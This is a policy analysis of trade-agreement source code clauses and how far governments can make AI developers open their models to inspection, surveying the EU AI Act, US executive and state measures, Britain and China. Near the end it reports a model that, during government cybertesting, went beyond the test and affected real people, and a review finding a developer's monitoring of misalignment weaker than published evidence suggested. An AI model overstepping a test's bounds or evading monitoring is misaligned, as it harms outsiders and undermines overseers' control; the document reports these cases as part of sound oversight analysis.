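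By then the formal review had begun. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA "in its current form", while Mexico and Canada supported another sixteen years. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that the agreement remains in force until July 2036, with a review every year until the three governments agree to extend it. The source code clause therefore still binds all three countries. The first two rounds of American talks with Mexico focused on industrial goods, steel and economic security, and Canada had not yet begun detailed negotiations.

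The think tanks that defend the clause disagree about whether to amend the digital chapter. In CSIS's *Reinforce, Don't Reopen*, Diego Marroquín Bitar recommends against reopening it because that would create uncertainty. He would instead deal with AI in a side letter on shared definitions of risk and safety standards. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) recommends amending the chapter, mainly to narrow its exception for government purchasing and to ban digital services taxes.

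### Canada and the EU

Canada has meanwhile agreed to new digital rules with the EU. When the talks opened in March 2026, one aim was to prevent forced transfers of source code, according to Digital Watch's *EU and Canada begin negotiations on a digital trade agreement*. Kroet (2026), in *EU, Canada aiming to conclude digital trade agreement by Oct 29-30 summit*, reported that source code was among the issues still open in August.

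Canada and the EU concluded talks on a digital trade agreement on 30 October. In early November their lawyers were still checking the text, and officials did not expect to publish it for months. Geist (2026), in *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*, expects it to follow the EU's recent agreements with Singapore and South Korea. The Singapore agreement protects companies from being forced to disclose source code. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* lists areas where Canada keeps its power to regulate, including privacy, cybersecurity, financial regulation and national security. The list does not include AI, but it is illustrative and several of the areas overlap with AI.

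Advice to the Canadian government before the talks had been divided. ITIF's *Comments to Global Affairs Canada Regarding a Possible Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) warned against "backdoors" that would let governments obtain source code despite a general ban. Leblond and Camilleri (2025) also opposed forced disclosure, except for legitimate public interest purposes. Which position makes more sense depends on whether governments mostly use such exceptions to help local companies or to protect the public.

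### Is the clause worth having?

Source code clauses entered trade agreements because governments had demanded code for reasons that had little to do with safety, and this is also the best argument for them. A company that refuses such a demand may lose a large market. Small software companies are the most exposed, because they may have little of value besides their code. A clause that only stopped governments from passing code to competitors would be hard to enforce, since the owner might never find out how a rival had obtained it.

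The security argument has some merit too. A government that holds copies of many companies' code is an attractive target for hackers, and officials could search the code for weaknesses to use themselves. But the danger comes mainly from collecting copies, and is much smaller if inspectors read the code without taking copies away, as lawyers in American patent cases do.

CCIA also argues that the USMCA rules have proved flexible and that no credible evidence shows them blocking reasonable American laws. Public Citizen's examples are mostly laws that are open to challenge. Its clearest case of a government retreating is Canada's digital services tax, which Canada withdrew in 2025 because of threatened American tariffs rather than a panel ruling. The absence of rulings is less reassuring than CCIA suggests, however, because the dispute over South Africa's Medicines Act delayed the law for years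 even though no court or panel ever ruled against it.

Critics mainly object to when regulators can see code. The campaign group Rethink Trade, which Warren and Schakowsky quote, says such rules stop governments from being able "to proactively monitor, investigate, review, or screen AI and algorithms". The word "proactively" matters because the USMCA and all ten tariff deals let regulators see code in a specific investigation. Warren and Schakowsky therefore exaggerate when they say the rules make accountability "virtually impossible". Their case against the rules is much stronger for pre-market checks, in which a regulator examines a product before anyone has reason to suspect it. Drug regulators work this way, and a rule that let them ask for a company's file only after patients had fallen ill would defeat their purpose.

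CCIA's own description of the clause supports the critics. CCIA says the ban in the new tariff deals keeps companies' core assets from being "exposed to regulators or competitors". The original argument for the clause was about competitors, and a regulator who reads the code in confidence does not transfer technology to anyone.

The same demand for disclosure can serve either purpose. Since March 2022 China has required companies to disclose information about their algorithms, and it has published summaries of 30 used by its largest platforms. Jones calls this the furthest-reaching initiative of its kind, and relates it to a wider concern about secret algorithms that decide matters such as credit and prison sentences. American officials could just as easily see it as a threat to trade secrets. Legal scholars disagree about whether the two purposes can be distinguished under trade law. Neha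 Mishra, whose work Jones cites, thinks the exceptions in trade agreements leave enough room to regulate AI, but expects tribunals to struggle to separate legitimate rules from protectionist ones. Other lawyers doubt that the exceptions are broad enough, so they are interested in the change in the UK–Singapore agreement.

A narrower rule could meet most of the companies' stated concerns. It would ban governments from passing code to competitors or using it commercially, but let regulators see it under a duty of confidence, before or after the product goes on sale. Article 39.3 already does much the same for drug data. Companies might still prefer a ban on access, because a regulator who never sees the code cannot leak it, and because inspection may uncover faults.

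### The same industry tactics, a different route

American companies led the push for both TRIPS and the new digital rules. A committee of about a dozen large firms led the lobbying for TRIPS, while technology companies have worked mostly through trade associations. Jones attributes the content of the digital rules partly to technology companies having more expertise and resources, and easier access to trade officials, than small businesses, consumer groups and trade unions. Technology companies reportedly spent €97 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, more than the drug industry.

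Software companies and drug companies used trade forums in almost the opposite order. The drug companies and their allies turned from WIPO to GATT and obtained one agreement that bound nearly every trading nation, and the United States then sought stricter terms country by country. Software companies first won their clause in regional and bilateral agreements, but failed to get it into the WTO's text. The wording therefore differs between agreements, and a country may have made different promises to the United States, the EU and its Pacific neighbours.

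The source of leverage also changed. The TPP and the USMCA were broad packages like the Uruguay Round, in which governments made concessions on one subject to gain on another, and the rules bound every member. The new tariff deals are closer to the Special 301 lists and the threats of sanctions that pushed India and Brazil towards patents on medicines. Indonesia accepted the source code clause in return for a lower tariff. In one respect, these terms are worse for the weaker side than those of TRIPS, because India at least obtained the promise of binding dispute settlement and an end to textile quotas, while the partners in the new deals remain open to further tariffs.

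Resistance to drug patents in the 1980s came mostly from developing countries, and American politicians took little notice until AIDS activists disrupted a presidential campaign. By contrast, some of the strongest objections to the source code clause come from members of Congress, because the USMCA restricts American regulators too. The 2023 withdrawal showed that this concern could change American policy. It applies less to the new tariff deals, in which the United States asks other governments to give up powers that it keeps for itself.

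## Would these clauses stop a regulator from examining an AI model?

Suppose a country passes a law on large AI models. A foreign developer must let an evaluator examine a model before releasing it there. The evaluator is a private firm that the government has appointed and bound to secrecy. It works on the developer's premises and takes no copies away. It sends the model questions through an interface, runs tests on the weights, and reads the training code and the results of the developer's own safety tests.

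No panel has yet ruled on a source code clause, so anyone judging these clauses has to go by their wording, which varies a great deal. Four clauses show the range: Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, Article 19.16 of the USMCA, Article 132-P of the UK's agreement with Ukraine, and Article 3.4 of the *Indonesia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) reprints the first two, and Jones and colleagues quote most of the third.

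A clause helps only developers from the countries it covers. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the CPTPP, so Article 14.17 would protect a Canadian or Japanese developer but not, in most cases, OpenAI. The USMCA protects American developers in Mexico and Canada. The Indonesian clause protects only American companies, and it may not be binding yet. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), in February both countries still had to complete domestic procedures, and Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called the deal "proposed" on 7 October.

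The table gives the most likely result for each part of the invented law.

| | CPTPP | USMCA | UK–Ukraine | US–Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the training code | Barred for mass-market software | Barred | Probably allowed, under an exception | Barred |
| Testing the weights | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Barred |
| Reading safety test results | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably barred |
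| Questioning the model through an interface | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Exception for checks before release | None | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| Private evaluator covered by the exception | No exception to use | Doubtful | Yes, if the government designates it | Doubtful |
| Who decides a complaint | A panel | A panel | A panel | The United States itself |

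### A condition of sale

The invented law makes access a condition of release, which all four clauses forbid in some form. The CPTPP and the USMCA ban governments from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. The Indonesian clause covers any condition for "doing business". The sentence Jones and colleagues quote from the Ukrainian agreement bans the requirement without mentioning a condition.

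This difference matters more once a model is on sale. The CPTPP has no exception that lets a regulator read code during an investigation, but it does let a government order changes to code so that software complies with the law. A regulator could therefore make a developer rewrite code that the regulator can't demand to see. A regulator investigating an accident could argue that the ban doesn't cover its request because the request is not a condition of sale. That argument would be weaker if a developer that refused had to leave the market.

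The CPTPP clause covers only mass-market software, which probably includes a chatbot with millions of users but may not include a model that a developer has adapted for one bank.

### Code, weights and interfaces

Neither the first three agreements nor the main text of the Indonesian deal defines "source code", so a panel would look for the term's ordinary meaning, as the Vienna Convention requires. Irion starts from the dictionary, which defines source code as a program in a source language, the form that programmers write and a computer converts into something it can run. The training code clearly fits this definition.

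Weights are a much worse fit for the term "source code", because they are a long list of numbers in no programming language. Irion argues that machine-learning algorithms count as source code even if a machine generated the code. That is a good argument about the programs that define and run a neural network, but a weaker one about the weights those programs load. Jones and colleagues are more worried, because they understand from computer scientists that "source code" has no settled definition and that people often use "code" for machine-learning models too. A panel might therefore stretch the term to cover models and even training data.

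The USMCA also covers algorithms, which it defines as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A developer could argue that its weights meet this definition because they fix the steps by which the model turns a question into an answer. But the clause covers only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and the weights are in a separate file. The Ukrainian agreement is even clearer, because a footnote excludes the expression of an algorithm "in any other form, including in prose". That would leave written descriptions unprotected, and arguably weights too.

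On the ordinary meaning of their words, the CPTPP and the USMCA would keep the evaluator from reading the training code but would not stop the rest of the examination. A government could drop the demand for code and still have the weights tested on the developer's machines, much as Casper and colleagues propose. It could not see directly what the training rewarded, but it could require the developer to describe this in writing.

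The Indonesian clause closes off this route by also protecting technology and "other proprietary knowledge", which surely includes weights and probably includes unpublished safety tests. Even querying an unreleased model might count as access to a technology. The exception for investigations is narrower than the ban and mentions only source code and the algorithms expressed in it. If weights are proprietary knowledge but not code, an Indonesian regulator could not use the exception to obtain them, even after an accident. Its best argument would again be that a request during an investigation is not a condition for doing business.

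Irion goes further and argues that application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other programs send a model questions and receive its answers, are themselves written in source code. On this view, the clauses would block even black-box testing. *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law* (Irion, 2021), an earlier study for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, concluded that a law requiring either white-box or black-box audits would breach the clause the EU was then proposing at the WTO.

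This reading of interfaces seems too broad. An evaluator who sends a question and reads the answer sees no more of the interface's code than a customer does. The argument is stronger if auditors need the code or technical details of an internal interface that the company keeps secret. Jones and colleagues think even a fairly narrow reading of "source code" could include interfaces, and recommend that any future clause expressly exclude them.

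### Checks before release

The exception in the USMCA and the Indonesian deal covers a "specific" investigation, inspection or examination. A government could argue that examining one named model before its release is a specific examination, just as a drug regulator examines one application at a time.

Most readers of the clause disagree. Irion reads the exception as covering case-by-case enforcement and thinks a general law requiring certification would breach the ban. Jones and colleagues report the criticism that the American agreements also leave no room for advance checks like those in the EU's AI Act. CCIA, an industry group, likewise says the clauses in the new tariff deals keep regulators from using "licensing, certification, or market entry requirements" to force disclosure. If every routine pre-sale check counted as a specific examination, the exception would cancel most of the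 ban's effect on regulators, and a panel would probably hesitate to read it that way.

The Ukrainian agreement leaves out the word "specific" and lets a regulator require code "in furtherance of" an investigation, inspection or examination. The exception also extends to a "designated conformity assessment body", which usually checks that products meet the rules before they go on sale. Both changes suggest the agreement would allow the invented law, and Jones and colleagues read the newer texts as covering checks before release as well as action afterwards.

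Indonesia has made other promises that affect advance checks. Under Article 2.2 of its deal, it must admit, without additional conformity assessment, American goods that meet American or international standards. An annex requires it to let accredited American bodies test and certify information technology products, and to accept US Food and Drug Administration approval as sufficient evidence that an American-made medical device meets Indonesian requirements. These rules concern goods, so they may not apply to a chatbot that runs on servers abroad. They probably would apply to a model built into a medical scanner, and Indonesia would then have to rely on the American check.

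### The evaluator

Under the USMCA and the Indonesian deal, the developer must make the code available "to the regulatory body". A private evaluator is not a regulatory body, although a government could say that the evaluator acts on its behalf. Even a public institute that tests models might not qualify if it has no power to regulate.

Outside experts can be very important in such cases. Irion recalls that American academics found the offending code in the investigation into Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions. Under any of the American texts, a regulator could demand the code for that kind of investigation, but whether it could pass the code to a university is less certain.

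The Ukrainian wording suits the invented law better, because the government can designate the private firm as a conformity assessment body. The firm has to operate in the country, which could exclude an evaluator that works only from California. The agreement does not define "conformity assessment body", and Jones and colleagues doubt that the term covers all the private auditors on whom the British government hopes to rely. They would have the exception cover any assessment "carried out by or on behalf of a regulatory body", whichever organisation does it.

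Some groups fall outside all four exceptions. Trade unions and consumer organisations may want to examine a system before an employer or a shop uses it, and so may local authorities that are not regulators. People in mediation or arbitration may also need to know how a system reached a decision, for example when a platform removes a user's post. Jones and colleagues point out that the exceptions mention courts but not mediation or arbitration.

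### Who can complain

Like the drug companies, the developer has to persuade its own government to complain. A panel can then hear the dispute under the CPTPP, the USMCA and the Ukrainian agreement.

The Indonesian deal has no panel, so the United States would judge for itself whether Indonesia had broken a promise. To get out, Indonesia would have to end the whole agreement, which takes 30 days' notice and would put its lower tariff at risk. *Malaysia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* requires 180 days' notice.

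### General exceptions

A government may still be able to defend a law that breaches a clause. Most trade agreements contain general exceptions modelled on Article XX of GATT and Article XIV of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). These exceptions protect measures necessary for purposes such as public morals, public order and human health. Public Citizen reports that governments failed in 47 of the 49 WTO cases in which they tried to use them.

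Rangel (2022), in *WTO General Exceptions*, explains Public Citizen's method, at a time when the count stood at 46 failures in 48. Rangel counted only cases in which the WTO had already found that the measure broke a rule, and treated several complaints as one if a single proceeding dealt with them. A defence then had to pass three tests:

- The measure must serve one of the listed purposes. Nine defences failed here.
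- It must be "necessary" for that purpose or, under some exceptions, "related to" it. Seventeen failed here.
- The government must not apply it in a way that discriminates unjustifiably between countries or disguises a restriction on trade. Twelve failed here.

These add up to 38 failures. In the other eight cases, the panel or the Appellate Body never considered the defence, mostly because a separate WTO agreement on food safety or technical standards applied. Counting these as failed attempts to satisfy the exception is misleading. Rangel also left out France's ban on asbestos, which the Appellate Body upheld in a dispute with Canada. It found that the ban broke no rule, so France did not need the exception, but agreed that the ban would have met the conditions. If the eight cases are left out and asbestos counts as a success, governments failed in 38 of 41 cases, or 93%, so the choice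 of method barely changes the result.

The figure is a weaker guide to whether a new law would survive. Governments tend to bring cases they expect to win, and the defending country loses about 91% of all WTO cases that reach a final ruling. The exceptions have therefore done only a little worse than other defences. A country that loses also does not always have to give up its policy. The 12 governments that failed the last test had already satisfied the first two, and could often have kept their policies by applying them more evenly. The United States did this with its rules on shrimp fishing and sea turtles, and its defence became one of the two successes.

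Public Citizen campaigns against these trade rules, but Japan's trade ministry, METI, which has the opposite interest, broadly agrees with its assessment. METI tells Japanese companies that most such justifications have failed and that foreign restrictions defended this way are likely to break WTO rules.

Necessity would be the hardest legal test for the invented law. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon clearly threatens human life, and the examination would help find out whether a model can do this. But the complaining government could propose alternatives that restrict trade less, such as black-box testing or accepting the results of an evaluator in the developer's own country. The regulator would have to show why these would not give it the same protection. It could point to the known weaknesses of black-box tests. Its case for examining the training code would be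 weaker, unless it could name a danger that tests on the weights would miss. To pass the last legal test, it would need to apply the same rules to local developers.

The body of the Indonesian deal contains no general exception. Malaysia's deal has a footnote recognising its "right to regulate in the public interest", but the footnote is attached to the rule against discriminating against American digital services, not to the source code clause. Public Citizen calls the footnote paltry and compares it with the WTO exceptions. Article 7.1 of Malaysia's deal may be more useful. In it, the United States and Malaysia recognise their rights under the WTO agreements, including the right to protect essential security and pursue other public policy objectives. Indonesia's deal has no equivalent of the footnote or Article 7.1.

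### Security and government purchasing

Irion regards the security exceptions as less demanding than the general exceptions. Under the CPTPP and the USMCA, a government may take measures that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. It would have a good claim to this protection if it examined whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but not if it tested a recruitment tool for bias.

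It is less clear how far a panel may question a government's judgment about its own security. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes this as a sticking point in talks on reforming the WTO's dispute system. Governments have also used the exception for measures that have little to do with arms. Russia invoked it after restricting Ukraine's transit trade, and the United Arab Emirates did so when Qatar complained of economic isolation, as *Security Exception in WTO Law* recounts. A country that stretched the exception to cover every AI rule would make it easier for its trading partners to use it to defend their tariffs.

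Governments have more freedom when they buy AI systems themselves. The CPTPP, the USMCA and the Indonesian deal all exclude government procurement, so a health ministry can make access to weights and code a term of its tender. Jones and colleagues still identify gaps. The exclusion may not cover a private company that runs a public service, or a supplier whose model the contractor uses. The Ukrainian source code article protects access under a "freely negotiated contract", which may not include a tender, where the buyer sets the terms. A government may also discover only years after signing that it needs to see something the contract doesn't cover.

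### How much room the newer texts leave

Other lawyers share Neha Mishra's view that governments can regulate AI within the exceptions. Mitchell, Let and Tang, whom Jones and colleagues quote, advise regulators to demand source code only when a system poses a high risk to public order, morals, life or health. Irion also thinks a law limited to high-risk systems would fit the general exceptions better than a broad one.

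Jones and colleagues answer that such a limit would itself seriously restrict inspection, and find it hard to see how it serves the public. They call the newer wording "significant progress", but would still prefer to drop the clause and rely on trade secret law. The European texts show why the wording matters. Under Article 207 of the EU's agreement with the UK, courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting the safety of users online can demand code without any further defence. A government that demands code in a certification procedure, however, has to rely on the general exceptions. The Ukrainian agreement puts the power to make such demands in the clause itself, so the regulator's demand is not a breach that it must justify.

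The newer wording helps only the countries whose agreements include it. The UK can offer Ukraine a better exception, but the CPTPP clause still binds it towards that agreement's other members. Some agreements avoid the problem by having no source code clause. One is the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which fifteen Asia-Pacific countries signed in 2020.

### The EU's AI Act

The best evidence that a clause has already changed a law comes from the EU. Jones and colleagues write that, while drafting the AI Act, the EU "had to reduce the scope of its regulatory ambitions" to stay consistent with its trade commitments on source code. They cite a 2023 article by the news site Euractiv. The claim is based on European Commission documents obtained by Irion, one of Jones's co-authors.

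The claim is plausible. In early 2021, before the Commission published its proposal, Irion warned that a source code clause could conflict with the advance checks the Commission was considering. By then the EU had accepted such clauses in its agreements with Japan and the UK. Under the proposal, designated bodies would check high-risk systems mainly by reading documents, though they could also review source code. The adopted Act gives authorities access to code only in limited circumstances.

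But the documents can't show that trade law was the main reason. Companies had their own reasons to resist disclosure, and officials who wanted a narrower power could have used the trade commitments as a convenient argument. Irion had predicted the conflict and so was not a neutral observer. Separating these causes would require comparing successive drafts and the objections to each.

If the account is right, the clause took effect without any complaint from Japan or the UK. South Africa at least passed its Medicines Act before the drug companies stopped it from taking effect, so campaigners could read the disputed sections and defend them. When officials narrow a power before a law is published, campaigners have no such text to defend, and the public may learn of the change only if someone requests the files.

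## What can governments make AI companies show them now?

As of late 2026, EU and Chinese laws require AI companies to open their systems to officials. The US and UK governments get access to the strongest models mostly because developers agree to it, though American developers have reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

### The EU's AI Act

National authorities in the EU handle most oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets credit. The European Commission and its AI Office oversee general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

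For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the Act entitles a national authority to full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used in training and testing, remotely if need be. The authority can get the source code only if it gives reasons, shows that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has already exhausted checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

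Articles 91 and 92 cover general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that providers must keep and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The documentation describes the model's design, how it was trained and where the data came from. For models with "systemic risk", it also includes safety tests and their results. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk.

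Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to establish whether a company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, and can demand access through an interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to allow tests on them. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

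Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. A smaller country could use such an arrangement to learn something about a model whose developer would ignore that country's requests.

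The confidentiality duty has applied since August 2025, and the powers to evaluate models since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rules on high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. National authorities therefore have little reason to use Article 74 yet. The same agreement gives the AI Office, instead of national authorities, supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

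The powers already in force still lack some procedures. Buza and Taha (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that in October the Commission was consulting on procedural rules for enforcing the Act, and that Italy had just designated its national authorities.

Even with procedures in place, the Commission would struggle to use Article 92 to examine a general-purpose model before its release. Companies don't need approval to put a model on sale, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before then. A developer can run a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

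Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to give the AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models by the time it goes on sale, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so the Commission would have to use its legal powers to get equivalent information from Meta.

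### Consent and pressure in Washington

No federal law entitles the American government to examine an AI model before its release. President Joe Biden came closest in 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to order developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

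In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

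Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, not to check product safety. They let the government stop a sale but give officials no defined right to see training data, test results or weights. In practice, a company has a strong reason to show officials what they ask for if they could suddenly stop sales of its best product. Drug regulators have the same kind of leverage, but they publish what an application must contain and what they will do with it.

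The administration has not published its framework. Conner lists basic questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating company may still share a model with other governments. In November The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about the framework. Secrecy about the terms could hurt the companies as well as the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a company's claim to compensation depended on what it had reason to expect when it handed over its data, which is hard to establish when outsiders cannot read the rules.

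On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies also signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI) and pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary and the companies pay the auditors, so the government gains no right to see what the auditors see.

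An older federal law, section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, lets the commission order companies to file detailed written reports even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about the effects of companion chatbots on children. The commission may not publish the trade secrets it obtains. The power produces documents and answers for the commission's work on consumer protection and competition, and was not designed for testing whether a model could help make a weapon.

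### State laws and pending bills

California and New York have gone further than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, the area the EU's AI Act handles worst.

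Companies may black out trade secrets in the documents they publish under the California law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not let state officials test a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates a supervisory office in the state's financial regulator. Both laws therefore entitle governments to certain information but rely on companies to provide it.

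Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government inspect AI models, but none had become law by early December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, as is required for new drugs. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The third proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

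*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes another plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The plan deals with how much AI already contributes to building its successors, which outsiders can hardly observe in a finished product.

### Britain and China

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 without statutory powers, so the institute depends on agreements with developers. These agreements can still give it deep access. In 2026 the institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with the safeguards that Anthropic places on its general-release models removed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute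 published its account on 4 August, more than two months before Anthropic's. A company that gives a public body access to a model therefore cannot count on a flattering report, which is to the institute's credit but may make other companies more cautious.

Under the Online Safety Act, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can require a company to let it watch remotely how an algorithm works, or to run a test while Ofcom looks on. The Act applies to services where users share content and to search services, so it covers some chatbots. Ofcom cannot use it to inspect a model that a company sells only to businesses.

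China's 2023 rules on generative AI impose the clearest duty to disclose. When the authorities inspect a service, its provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its rules for labelling the data and how its algorithms work, and must give technical help. Officials must keep commercial secrets confidential. Before launch, a public service that could influence opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. This is a true pre-market check, but its main purpose is political. The technical standard for these assessments lists violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks. The leading American chatbots are not offered in mainland China, so few foreign developers have had to decide whether to comply.

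### xAI's suit against California

American companies can also argue that the Constitution protects their secrets. On 29 December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including where it came from and when they collected it. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI argues that the quality and uniqueness of training data are central to a model's performance, and that forced publication takes its property without compensation. xAI also relies on its rights to free speech and due process.

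In March 2026 a federal district court refused to suspend California's AI transparency law while xAI's challenge to it continues. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court accepted xAI's right to sue, partly because California would not promise not to enforce the law against the company, but found its trade-secret claim too abstract. To succeed, xAI had to show that the specific information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret. The headline of Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense* overstates the result. The court decided only that xAI's chances of winning were too low to justify blocking the law for now, and a fuller record could lead to a different ruling.

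According to Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms, OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without going to court. That makes xAI's fears look exaggerated, but it may also mean that the summaries reveal very little. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator might learn a data set's name and collection period, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

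xAI's better argument concerns timing. The law covers systems released since January 2022, more than two years before California enacted it, and xAI could say that it had no reason to expect such a duty when it gathered its data. California can reply that it never promised secrecy, and that xAI goes on selling its products there knowing the rules. *Monsanto* supports the state on both points, though Monsanto gave its data to a regulator and xAI would be giving its summary to everyone.

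The federal appeals court for the region heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had filed a brief supporting the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public knows about the systems that shape the information it receives, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. The case is about publication. Even a company that proved its data sets were trade secrets would have a much weaker claim against an official who reads about them in confidence, because they would still be secret.

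### What redaction hides

Courts never review most of the secrecy that outside evaluators encounter, because evaluators get access through an agreement and the company writes much of it. Anthropic has been unusually open about these arrangements, so its dealings with METR are the best example of how they work.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted risk report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers do not want. METR reviewed the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do much harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would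 detect a higher risk.

Part of this judgment came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had only the published report would have trusted the monitoring too much, however carefully they read it. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses also shows people how to evade it, but the redaction still hid evidence against the company's case.

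The terms of the review were also weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They could see the examples Anthropic chose to include in its internal version, but could not look for others. Anthropic could veto publication or cut any passage. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusion at Anthropic's request, but if a company did use such a veto, the public would see no sign of it.

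On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms, under which METR staff would receive access similar to that of employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it wants evaluators to see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

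The first results appeared on 5 November, and they show that access can improve a lot without the public seeing much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

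One difference between the private and public versions did come out. Drawing on METR's work, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public sentence was not false, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic's own staff were. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning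 threshold.

Redactions do not always matter this much. In its *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year, METR stated that, except where noted, the four companies involved had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to take METR's word for this.

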